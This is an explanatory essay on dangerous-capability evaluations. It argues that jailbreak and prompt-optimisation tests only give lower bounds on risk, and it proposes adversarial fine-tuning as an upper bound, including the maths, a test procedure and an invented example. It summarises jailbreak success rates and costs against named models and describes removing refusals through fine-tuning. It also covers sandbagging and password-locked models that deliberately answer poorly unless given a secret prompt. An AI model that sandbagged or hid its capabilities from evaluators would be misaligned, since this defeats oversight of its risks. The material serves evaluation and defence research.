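# Fine-tuning as an upper bound on jailbreaks and prompt optimisation in AI safety evaluations

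## What safety evaluations measure, and why prompts alone give a lower bound

The text a large language model produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Before a model is released, its developer, and sometimes a government institute, tests whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by advising on a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network. Such a test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, requires a model, a set of tasks, a way to score the answers, and a decision that depends on the score.

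The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a typical case. The institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, and had experts with doctorates or similar experience answer them. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were beating them by up to 60%.

Developers use scores like these to help choose safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI treats three new models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It puts them below "Critical", its highest level, in cybersecurity, partly because they failed to carry out complete attacks on their own in testing, and it chose safeguards to match these ratings. If the tests had missed an ability, those safeguards would suit weaker models than the ones OpenAI sells.

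### Two reasons for a low score

A model can score low on a capability test because it cannot do the task or because it refuses to. Developers train most released models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal looks like a failure on the test even if the model can do the task. In that case, someone who wants the model to do the task only has to find a way around the refusal, rather than teach the model something new.

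*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, gives separate scores for a model's knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of the answers it gives. A knowledge test alone overstates the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions on the few it answers, so measuring only resistance understates the risk.

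Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to comply with every request. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists such versions among what a developer can offer outside testers. In principle, a model could also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The UK institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, though some models could sandbag when instructed to.

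### Attacking the prompt and changing the weights

A black-box attack uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The attacker writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators call a jailbreak universal if it works across many different harmful requests.

Prompt optimisation automates the search for prompts. A program proposes prompts, scores the replies and keeps revising the prompts to raise the score, without changing the model's weights. The program is often a language model, with a second one judging the replies.

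Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example requests with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent.

Either method can adjust every weight, but LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices alongside them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the trainer adjusts about 131,000 numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million unchanged.

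### The worst prompt found and the worst prompt there is

Suppose that evaluators try a set of prompts T and record the highest score any of them produces, where a high score means a harmful or dangerously capable reply. Write P for the set of all possible prompts and s(p) for the score that prompt p produces. Since T is only a part of P,

max over T of s(p) ≤ max over P of s(p).

The evaluation reports the left side, but the people deciding on a release want to know the right side. One successful attack proves that the right side is at least as high as the result it achieved, while a failed campaign is evidence only about the prompts in T and similar prompts.

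Evaluators cannot try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 such strings, while the number of particles is usually estimated at roughly 10^80. Real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens.

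The inequality applies to ability as much as to refusal. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the instructions and tools that let it act on a computer. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same weights. So a score can be a lower bound even when the evaluators were trying hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Strictly, an upper bound is a value that no attack in the stated class can exceed. A test at maximum reasoning effort does not supply one, because a better prompt or scaffold might still raise the score.

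A null result therefore has to come with a description of the search behind it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives an unusually explicit one. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It calculated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that this result is "not a certificate of safety". It had held some attacks back, and for some models an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by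 about ten.

The results for Claude Fable 5 also depend on what an evaluation measures. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested four families of jailbreak technique on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. According to *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), AI4I's summary of the campaign, the best attack had a confirmed success rate of 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. This is consistent with FAR.AI's report of "no universal jailbreak found", because FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least three in four requests. But a reader who saw only that report might well have expected a success rate closer to zero.

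Testers also keep finding new attacks, and the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one system's safeguards. Breaking those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a jailbreak nobody had used before. Defences had improved, but a team that stopped after six hours would have reported no universal jailbreak for the later system. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

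### A fixed attacker and a stronger target

The tightness of the lower bound depends on who searches for the prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect. They used language models in place of human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, because benchmarks can measure a language model's general ability. To stop the attacking models from refusing the job, they first fine-tuned them with LoRA on close to 1,500 harmful examples. Then they ran four published jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. For each pair, they took the most successful method and recorded the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded.

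Stronger attackers did better, roughly in proportion to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Success fell sharply once the target outscored the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe the pattern with a straight line on a transformed scale:

logit(success rate) = k · [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b,

where a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target, and logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). The median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With those values, an attacker that exactly matches its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. For a human they assume an exam score of 0.898. The formula then gives a human about 11% against a target that scores 0.95, and about 2% against one that scores 0.98.

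This complicates evaluations that rely on prompts. A falling success rate may partly reflect safer models, but the same data show that a stronger attacker succeeds more often against the same targets. As models improve, the same team's results may fall further and further below what a stronger attacker could achieve, and that attacker may appear only after release. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

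The forecast about humans is the weakest part of the study, because no humans took part in the attacks. People also reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the four methods do not capture, and a stronger method shifts the whole curve. Four early Llama models were far harder to break than their exam scores would suggest. The UK AI Security Institute, using data from human attackers in a public competition, found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance (R² = 0.097), and attributes resistance mostly to how much effort the developer put into defences. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instruction and took the best attack on each, while the institute averaged over a curated set of attacks on systems with very uneven protection. If the institute is right, evaluators cannot count on models becoming harder to break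 as they improve. Either way, a team that fails to break a model cannot tell from the score whether the defences are good or its own skill is limited.

### No natural limit on the attack

Even a far more skilful searcher could not finish the search, because it has no boundary. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument by comparing language models with image classifiers, the focus of much earlier research on adversarial attacks. An attacker might alter a picture of a cat until the classifier gives it the wrong label. The alteration has to be small, because if the picture became one of a dog, "dog" would be the right label. So researchers fixed a limit, for instance that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range, and studied what could happen inside it. For some defences they could even prove that no permitted change would alter the label, which gave them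 an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve within the limit.

An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture, but any string of text counts as a possible jailbreak, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Jailbreaks are also harder to search for. An image attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the error fastest, but text comes in separate tokens, so gradients guide the search poorly. Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks often come from human experts and that optimisation misses them. That may be changing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

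Rando and colleagues argue that a rule against ever producing certain outputs is hard to define and harder to check, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. They are answering the objection that jailbreaks should be the easier problem, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to label cats and dogs correctly. Researchers could make the problem better defined by imposing a limit, such as a fixed prompt length. The paper favours well-defined problems for scientific work, but anyone deciding whether to release a model has to consider real attackers, who have no reason to respect the limit.

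### Prompts, a fine-tuning service, or the weights

Evaluators can use methods beyond prompting only if the developer gives them the necessary access. Most outside evaluators can only prompt the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access is often limited to this and remains at the developer's discretion. The developer can make prompting more informative by switching off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, or by providing a helpful-only version of the model, but the evaluator still only writes prompts and reads responses. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

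With a fine-tuning service, the evaluator uploads training examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the evaluator sends prompts to the copy without ever receiving the weights. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data gives "a more reliable upper-bound" on capability, provided the developer does not filter the data. The UK AI Security Institute often lacks this access, and says this is one reason it may be underestimating what models can do.

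An evaluator who has a model's weights can choose any training method, decide which parts of the model to change and inspect its internal workings. Everyone, including criminals, has this access to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer cannot patch copies that other people hold, so fine-tuning is one of the attacks to expect. Users of a closed model may only be able to prompt it, so they could not make the changes that fine-tuning makes.

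A fine-tuned copy of a model could still help evaluators estimate how much harmful behaviour untried prompts could elicit. Rando and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change the weights as well as the prompt is strictly more powerful than one who can only write prompts, but they warn that attacks on the weights involve many more training settings and so more ways for an evaluator to go wrong. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineers, who design buildings to bear several times the load expected in ordinary use. By the same reasoning, a model that stays harmless under fine-tuning, the stronger attack, should stay harmless under prompts. Argument and experiment are needed to establish whether this principle applies to language models.

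## The argument for fine-tuning as an upper bound, and how the test is run

For language models, the principle that engineers apply to buildings has a short proof. Write s(p, w) for the score that prompt p produces on a model with weights w, and w₀ for the weights of the released model. The best score that any prompt can reach on the released model is

B = max over p in P of s(p, w₀).

Now suppose that evaluators may change the weights before they write a prompt. Let Δ be a list of changes, with one number for each weight in the model. The evaluation's rules permit changes to some weights only, so let m, the mask, be a list of the same length with a 1 for each permitted weight and a 0 for every other. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written m ⊙ Δ, cancels any change to a forbidden weight. The best score within reach is then

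F = max over Δ and over p in P of s(p, w₀ + m ⊙ Δ).

The evaluators are allowed to leave the released model unchanged. If they do, they can still try every possible prompt on it, so they can reach B. Therefore F ≥ B.

The proof does not depend on how language models work, but it requires the attacker and the evaluators to use the same test, scoring and rules for prompts. If the attacker may write a new prompt for each harmful request, while the evaluators give their fine-tuned copy one fixed prompt for all of them, the attacker's average score could be higher.

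Evaluators would not need F if they could compute B. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof converts a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and a task, such that a suitable prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is still NP-hard when the prompt has to produce only one answer to one query. This is a worst-case result, so the search may be easier on a particular model, but evaluators cannot count on that.

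### Why some weights stay frozen

The inequality holds for any mask. A mask of zeros lets no weights change, so F equals B. Letting more weights change can raise F but never lower it, so the upper bound stays valid but may be much too high.

Which weights evaluators train should depend on the threat they are testing. A prompt acts only through the weights that the provider serves. Suppose a provider removes a component specialised in virology before offering a model to the public. If evaluators put the component back and trained it, they would learn what someone with access to it could do, but no prompt to the public model gives that access. They should leave it out and train the remaining weights, as researchers do in experiments with removable modules. Similarly, if a separate filter screens the model's answers, retraining it to approve everything would measure what an attacker who can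 switch it off could do. In a test of the whole deployed system, the filter stays in place and its weights stay frozen.

With an open-weight model, users can change everything the developer published, so the mask contains only ones. LoRA fits either case because evaluators can merge its changes into the existing weights, leaving the tuned model with no more parts than the released one.

### The training run that evaluators measure

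F is as far out of reach as B. In practice, evaluators run some training, which produces one particular change Δ̂, and then try a modest set of prompts T′ on the result. They record

M = max over p in T′ of s(p, w₀ + m ⊙ Δ̂).

M cannot exceed F, because it comes from one search among the many that F covers. B cannot exceed F either, but the proof doesn't determine the order of M and B, so M could be lower than B.

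A prompt attack can raise a model's score more than fine-tuning does. Che and colleagues attacked a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model from which nobody had tried to remove any knowledge, and scored it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge with dangerous uses. The model scored 0.70 before any attack. The best prompt attack raised this to 0.75, while the best attack on its weights or internal activations reached only 0.71. An evaluator who took 0.71 as the upper bound would have set it four percentage points too low. The model's original score probably already reflected most of its knowledge, so fine-tuning had little to recover.

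Evaluators can partly protect themselves by reporting the higher of M and the best result from their own prompt attacks. The reported number is then at least as high as the result of any attack they know about, though an attack they have not found may still score higher.

M is certain to be at least B if three conditions hold. First, some permitted weight change must match or improve on the effect of the best prompt. Second, training must find such a change with the available data and computing power. Third, the test must contain questions that reveal the difference.

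The proof that F ≥ B needed no such conditions because it assumed that evaluators could use the best prompt on the unchanged model. Real evaluators do not know the best prompt, so they give the tuned copy ordinary prompts and rely on training to have the same effect.

### Putting a prompt into the weights

When evaluators already have a prompt, they can try to train its effect into the weights directly, which is called prompt distillation. They run the released model with the prompt in front of many different requests and save the replies. Then they train a copy of the model to give the same replies to the same requests without the prompt. If the copy matched the prompted original perfectly, it would get the same score without the prompt as the original gets with it.

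Nobody can distil a prompt that nobody has found. What matters for the ceiling is whether a suitable weight change exists for every prompt, including the unknown ones, and there is some mathematics on this. A transformer consists of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. Let a be the output of the attention layer for some token when the prompt is absent, a + δ the output when it is present, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding

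ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W has exactly the same effect as the prompt. The check takes one line. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, which equals W(a + δ), and that is what the network would have received with the prompt in place. The change has rank 1, which makes it as small as a LoRA change can be.

This formula applies to a simplified block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to multi-layer models with the designs used in Gemma, Llama and Mistral. In tests on two small Gemma 3 models, the patched models without the prompt gave almost exactly the same next-token probabilities as the originals with it.

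The vectors a and δ differ from token to token, so Goldwaser and colleagues recompute the patch for every token the model writes, running the prompt each time. Fine-tuning produces a single change, ΔW, for every token of every conversation. To match all the patches exactly, ΔW would have to satisfy ΔW·aᵢ = W·δᵢ for each token i. A solution is guaranteed if the vectors aᵢ are linearly independent, but in a layer of width d at most d vectors can be, and a few conversations together contain more than d tokens. With more than d tokens, usually no ΔW satisfies every equation, and the patches can only be approximated. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) does this by choosing the fixed patch with the smallest squared error over a sample of tokens.

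Ordinary fine-tuning is less constrained than this, because it can adjust every layer and only has to match the prompt's score, not every number inside the network. So some fixed weight change probably does as well as most jailbreaks, which mainly turn a refusal into compliance. This seems less likely for a prompt that contains fifty pages of reference material, because training would have to store those pages in the weights. Evaluators can handle that case by giving the fine-tuned model the same pages.

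### What training can do that prompts cannot

How far F lies above B depends on the opposite comparison. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied what a model can learn from its context alone, using two methods stronger than text prompts. A soft prompt replaces the vectors that stand for tokens with any vectors the trainer chooses, including ones that match no word. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, and a prefix can imitate every soft prompt, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to a text prompt in the same position.

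Inside an attention layer, token i spreads its attention over the tokens it reads, with a share Aᵢⱼ going to token j. Suppose that a prefix s takes a share αᵢ of this attention. Each of the old shares then becomes

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ.

All of them shrink by the same factor. If the token attended twice as much to one word as to another before, it still does. The layer's output changes from tᵢ to

t′ᵢ = αᵢVs + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ,

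where V is a fixed matrix of the model. The prefix weakens the old output and pushes it in the direction Vs, which is the same for every input. Full fine-tuning can change the matrices that determine the shares.

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on very small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix got 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting in either order, adding one and adding two) but had no way to tell which was wanted. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. On a larger model with the same four skills, a prefix could also combine two of them, sorting and then adding one, in 93% of cases. A prefix scored 1% on a task that required a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a further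 test on this counting task, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

The LoRA result matters most for safety evaluations because even a tiny weight change can add something new to a model, while prompts seem able only to select and combine what it has already learned. F may therefore lie well above B, and an evaluator cannot rule out new learning just because the fine-tune was small. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction from a Bayesian starting point. It treats a prompt as evidence that a pretrained model uses to narrow down which of its training tasks it is facing, and concludes that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by tuning weights.

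Petrov and colleagues note that the exact limit applies only within one attention layer. In a deeper model, the push from one layer does alter attention in the next, though less flexibly than fine-tuning would. They add that the limit does not necessarily apply to text placed after the user's input, where some automated jailbreaks put their text. They used toy models and left large ones to later work. They have also softened their claim. In the first version, of October 2023, they wrote that context-based methods were "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and could not learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the April 2024 revision, they wrote that these methods are "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

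Other results seem to point the opposite way. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), the same three researchers show that a prefix can make some fairly small transformers imitate a very broad class of functions. *Ask, and it shall be given*, presented at a 2025 conference, proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute anything computable, given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026) go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* by doing without pretraining. They construct soft prompts that make one attention layer with random weights approximate any function in a large family.

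Yu and colleagues explain why several of these universality proofs are consistent with their own results on the limits of prompting. The proofs use soft prompts or a transformer designed for the purpose, whereas an attacker has text and a model that somebody else trained. For the attacker's situation, Yu and colleagues prove that there are sets of queries for which no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by a prompt of reasonable length. Short prompts fall short mostly because there are fewer of them than there are long answers. Very long prompts outweigh the query, so the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions. These theorems concern extreme lengths and arbitrary answers, so they confirm that prompts have limits but don't show how close a real model's B comes to its F.

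### Elicited and taught ability

The random network of Hsu and Lai contains no learned knowledge, so any ability it shows when prompted must come from the prompt. This makes it hard to say which abilities a model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers informal definitions. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses a capability if it would give such answers under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from evaluators if the model possesses it but they do not know a prompt that brings it out.

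Fine-tuning can also teach a model new knowledge. If evaluators train a model on thousands of pages of virology and it then answers virology questions, part of its score may reflect what it learned from those pages. The score would then overestimate what prompts could elicit from the original model. How much this matters depends on the threat. With an open-weight model, a taught ability is as dangerous as an elicited one, because attackers can run the same training. Attackers who can only prompt the model may still be able to paste some of the same pages into the prompt.

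Evaluators can find out how much a training run teaches by repeating it on a control, a model that they know lacks the ability. Researchers who study what language models encode about grammar have used this check for some years. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested for this information by training a prefix and measuring how well the model then performed. The prefix might have learned the task by itself, so the paper repeated the training on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. That version scored barely better than always giving the most common answer, which suggests that the prefix had learned little beyond which answer was most common.

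A random network is a poor control for a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the general ability needed to make sense of the training data. A better control is a model of the same size and general ability whose developer filtered the dangerous subject out of its training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use such models for comparison in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They expect that fine-tuning with substantially more data or computing power would partly restore an ability even in a model that was never trained on the filtered material.

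Training a filtered twin of a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so most evaluators would have to use an older or smaller model as the control. That model may learn more slowly than the one under test, in which case the control would understate how much the tested model learned from the training.

### Running the test

The steps below follow from the definition of F and from the ways in which M can miss B.

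1. State the threat. Evaluators write down who the attacker is, whether that person can send prompts, use a fine-tuning service or download the weights, and what score would change the decision about release.

2. Fix the permitted weights to match the threat. Removed components stay out, and protected ones stay frozen.

3. Choose the training data. To remove refusals, evaluators need examples of compliance. To bring out an ability, they need good demonstrations or a reliable way to reward success. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations with many errors, or ones the model could not imitate, left performance low however many they used. Reinforcement learning has a different weakness: it cannot reward a success that the model never produces. The test questions, and close paraphrases of them, stay out of the data.

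4. Set a budget for examples and computing power before training starts. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, while Roland and colleagues used 512 text sequences in their larger experiments, about half a million tokens. A small budget may fail to bring out an ability, and a large one may teach it, so it helps to measure at several sizes. If the score is still rising at the largest, the run has not found its limit.

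5. Train in several ways, for example with LoRA and with all permitted weights, by imitation and by reward, and at different learning rates. The highest result counts. A single failed run may only reflect a badly chosen setting.

6. Keep the best checkpoint. Trainers save copies of a model as they go, and the last copy is often not the strongest. Roland and colleagues keep the one that best predicts text they have set aside. If the aim is a ceiling on harmful answers, evaluators can select on a separate set of harmful requests instead, since a model that predicts virology papers well may still refuse to discuss them.

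7. Try prompts on the tuned copy, including every jailbreak and optimised prompt that worked on the released model. F is a maximum over weights and prompts together, and a tuned copy with a plain prompt covers only part of it. Prompt optimisation has also outperformed training on some tasks, so the prompt search deserves a serious budget of its own.

8. Give the control model the same data, budget, methods and prompts. The prompts belong here because a prompt that also works on the control may be carrying the ability with it.

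9. Score everything on held-out questions that nobody used for training, for choosing a checkpoint or for optimising a prompt.

The last step greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Yu and colleagues give a formula for how many questions a test needs if its score is to be accurate for every prompt up to a given length, even one optimised on those same questions. For prompts of up to 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 940,000 questions. If the evaluators choose one model and one prompt before opening a fresh test, 185 questions are enough for the same accuracy, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality). A dangerous-capability test with a few hundred questions can therefore measure a fixed attack this accurately, but the same accuracy isn't guaranteed for a prompt that someone tuned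 on the test.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the public can prompt a model but cannot train or download it. Evaluators give it a test of dangerous biology, marked out of 100 and large enough that sampling error doesn't matter. The released model scores 10. The best jailbreak raises the score to 35, the best optimised prompt to 42, and adversarial fine-tuning to 60. The control is a similar model whose developer filtered biology out of its training data. The same fine-tuning raises its score from 8 to 30.

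The optimised prompt produced an uplift of 32 points on the released model, which proves that B is at least 42. This was 7 points more than the best jailbreak achieved, so the jailbreak campaign had missed a more effective prompt. A third search might do better again, but we can't estimate how much better from these results.

The fine-tune scored 18 points above the best prompt. The evaluators can check only that a proposed ceiling lies above every attack they know, and this one does. A score of 38 would have shown that the training had failed as a ceiling. But passing the check does not prove that B is below 60, and the 18 points do not measure how much further prompts could go. They may consist of ability that a better prompt would bring out, ability that only a weight change can bring out, ability that the training taught, or a mixture.

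The control gained 22 points, so this training can teach a good deal of biology to a model that knows little. Subtracting those 22 points from 60 doesn't give a valid corrected ceiling, because the result is 38 and a prompt has already reached 42. The subtraction assumes that training taught both models the same amount, but the released model may have already known most of the material and so had less to learn.

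Comparing the two models' gains is a safer use of the control. The released model gained 50 points and the control gained 22. If the two models learn about equally fast, the 28-point difference suggests that the released model had hidden ability. The difference does not set an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. The evaluators should also try the optimised prompt on the control. If the control's score stays near 8, the prompt was drawing on knowledge in the released model. If it jumps to 35, much of the ability was probably in the prompt.

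Suppose the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that could score 70 under attack. If a thorough fine-tune stopped at 60, that is a good reason, though not a proof, to think that prompts will stay below 70. If the threshold were 50, the prompt attacks alone would have cleared the model, but the fine-tuning result would not. The evaluators have not shown that any prompt reaches 50, so they can either search for one or recommend safeguards as if one existed.

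If the developer published the weights, any user could repeat the training, so the gain that the control showed would no longer be a reason to discount the score of 60. An attacker could certainly reach that score, so it would be a lower bound on what a more determined attacker could do.

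## Password-locked models: recovering a capability that a secret prompt unlocks

The evaluators in the invented example could compare their fine-tuned score only with scores from the prompts they had found. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues devised a stricter check. They trained capable models to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew the password, they could measure how much ability it unlocked. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password, as an outside evaluator would have to, and tested whether the models performed as well as they had with it.

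The password contains no help with the task, so by their definitions a locked model has the ability but shows it only when the prompt includes the password. The team had to build such models because researchers know of few natural cases. In one case the team mentions, some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

Write L for the locked model's score without the password and K for its score with the password. M is again the score after fine-tuning. The share of the hidden ability that fine-tuning recovers is

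R = (M − L) / (K − L).

The password is one of the prompts that B covers, so K ≤ B. If R is below 1, then M < K ≤ B, and the fine-tune has failed as an upper bound. If R is 1 or more, the fine-tune has at least matched one very good prompt, but a better one may exist.

### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues lock a model by supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of example. The target answer comes from a strong model when the request has the password at its start and end, and from a much weaker model when the password is missing. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop other odd sentences from unlocking the model, they put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a list of chess moves, in 80% of the weak examples.

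They did this for four realistic tasks. In the critique task, the model explains why a piece of code is wrong, and an automated measure compares its explanation with a reference written by GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam similar to MMLU-Pro.

| Task | Problems | Model that was locked | Weak model it imitates | Best demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
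| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The problems used for locking, for unlocking and for the final score were all different.

For code, mathematics and critiques, the team made the strong model from the same base model as the locked one. Some change to the locked model's weights must therefore work as well as the password, because replacing them with the strong model's weights would. If fine-tuning does worse than the password on these tasks, the training has failed to find such a change.

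### What good demonstrations recover

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. When the team used a single demonstration, they trained on it at least 256 times. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of this gain must come from ability the model already had.

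Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that more were needed because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which contains little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a long solution demonstrates competent work in every line. Many dangerous-capability tests are multiple-choice, so an evaluator who trains on a handful of their questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has no hidden capability.

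The team picked whichever of three training durations scored best on the test problems. This makes fine-tuning look slightly better than it would for an evaluator who doesn't use the test problems to choose the duration.

Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's ability in others. After training on one branch of mathematics, the model recovered its performance on the rest. A model locked on both code and mathematics regained much of its ability in one after training on the other, even when each had its own password. The transfer was less consistent across MMLU subjects. If this held generally, evaluators who cannot produce good demonstrations of weapons-related tasks could train on harmless problems instead.

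As a sanity check, the team fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's poor answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though these answers were no better than those the locked models already gave. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training could slightly weaken this kind of lock.

### Where fine-tuning fell short

The locked model's code critiques never reached the password score, even with the reference critiques as demonstrations. The strong model had learned from those critiques and then improved on them through training that rewarded better answers, so imitating them could not take the locked model as far. Using the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations brought the score very close to the password score. Supervised training could therefore recover nearly all of the capability, but only with examples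 that a real evaluator would not have. With the best demonstrations that an evaluator could plausibly collect, M stayed below K.

Fine-tuning recovered less of the capability when the demonstrations were poor. The team also trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes. The trained models outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below the level the password unlocks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, including the wrong ones, so adding more flawed examples does not correct the flaws.

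An evaluator may miss this failure because a score that levels off as the training set grows can look like the limit of the model's capability when it is only the limit of the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities. The problem grows as models improve, since good demonstrations are hardest to obtain for a model that outperforms the people and models available to write them.

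Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone must be able to tell good answers from bad ones. In expert iteration, one of the methods the team used, the model answers 640 problems and then trains on the 64 best answers. This repeats 50 times. Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at it. They also failed on models locked to produce random text.

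Fifty rounds of 640 answers make 32,000 attempts. If a locked model solved one problem in 100,000, it would have about a 27% chance of even one success in the whole run. Without a success, every answer has the same score, so the trainer picks 64 wrong answers at random and the model learns nothing useful. The password would still unlock the full ability at once. M can therefore stay close to L while K is high, and the flat training curve looks the same as it would for a model that lacks the ability.

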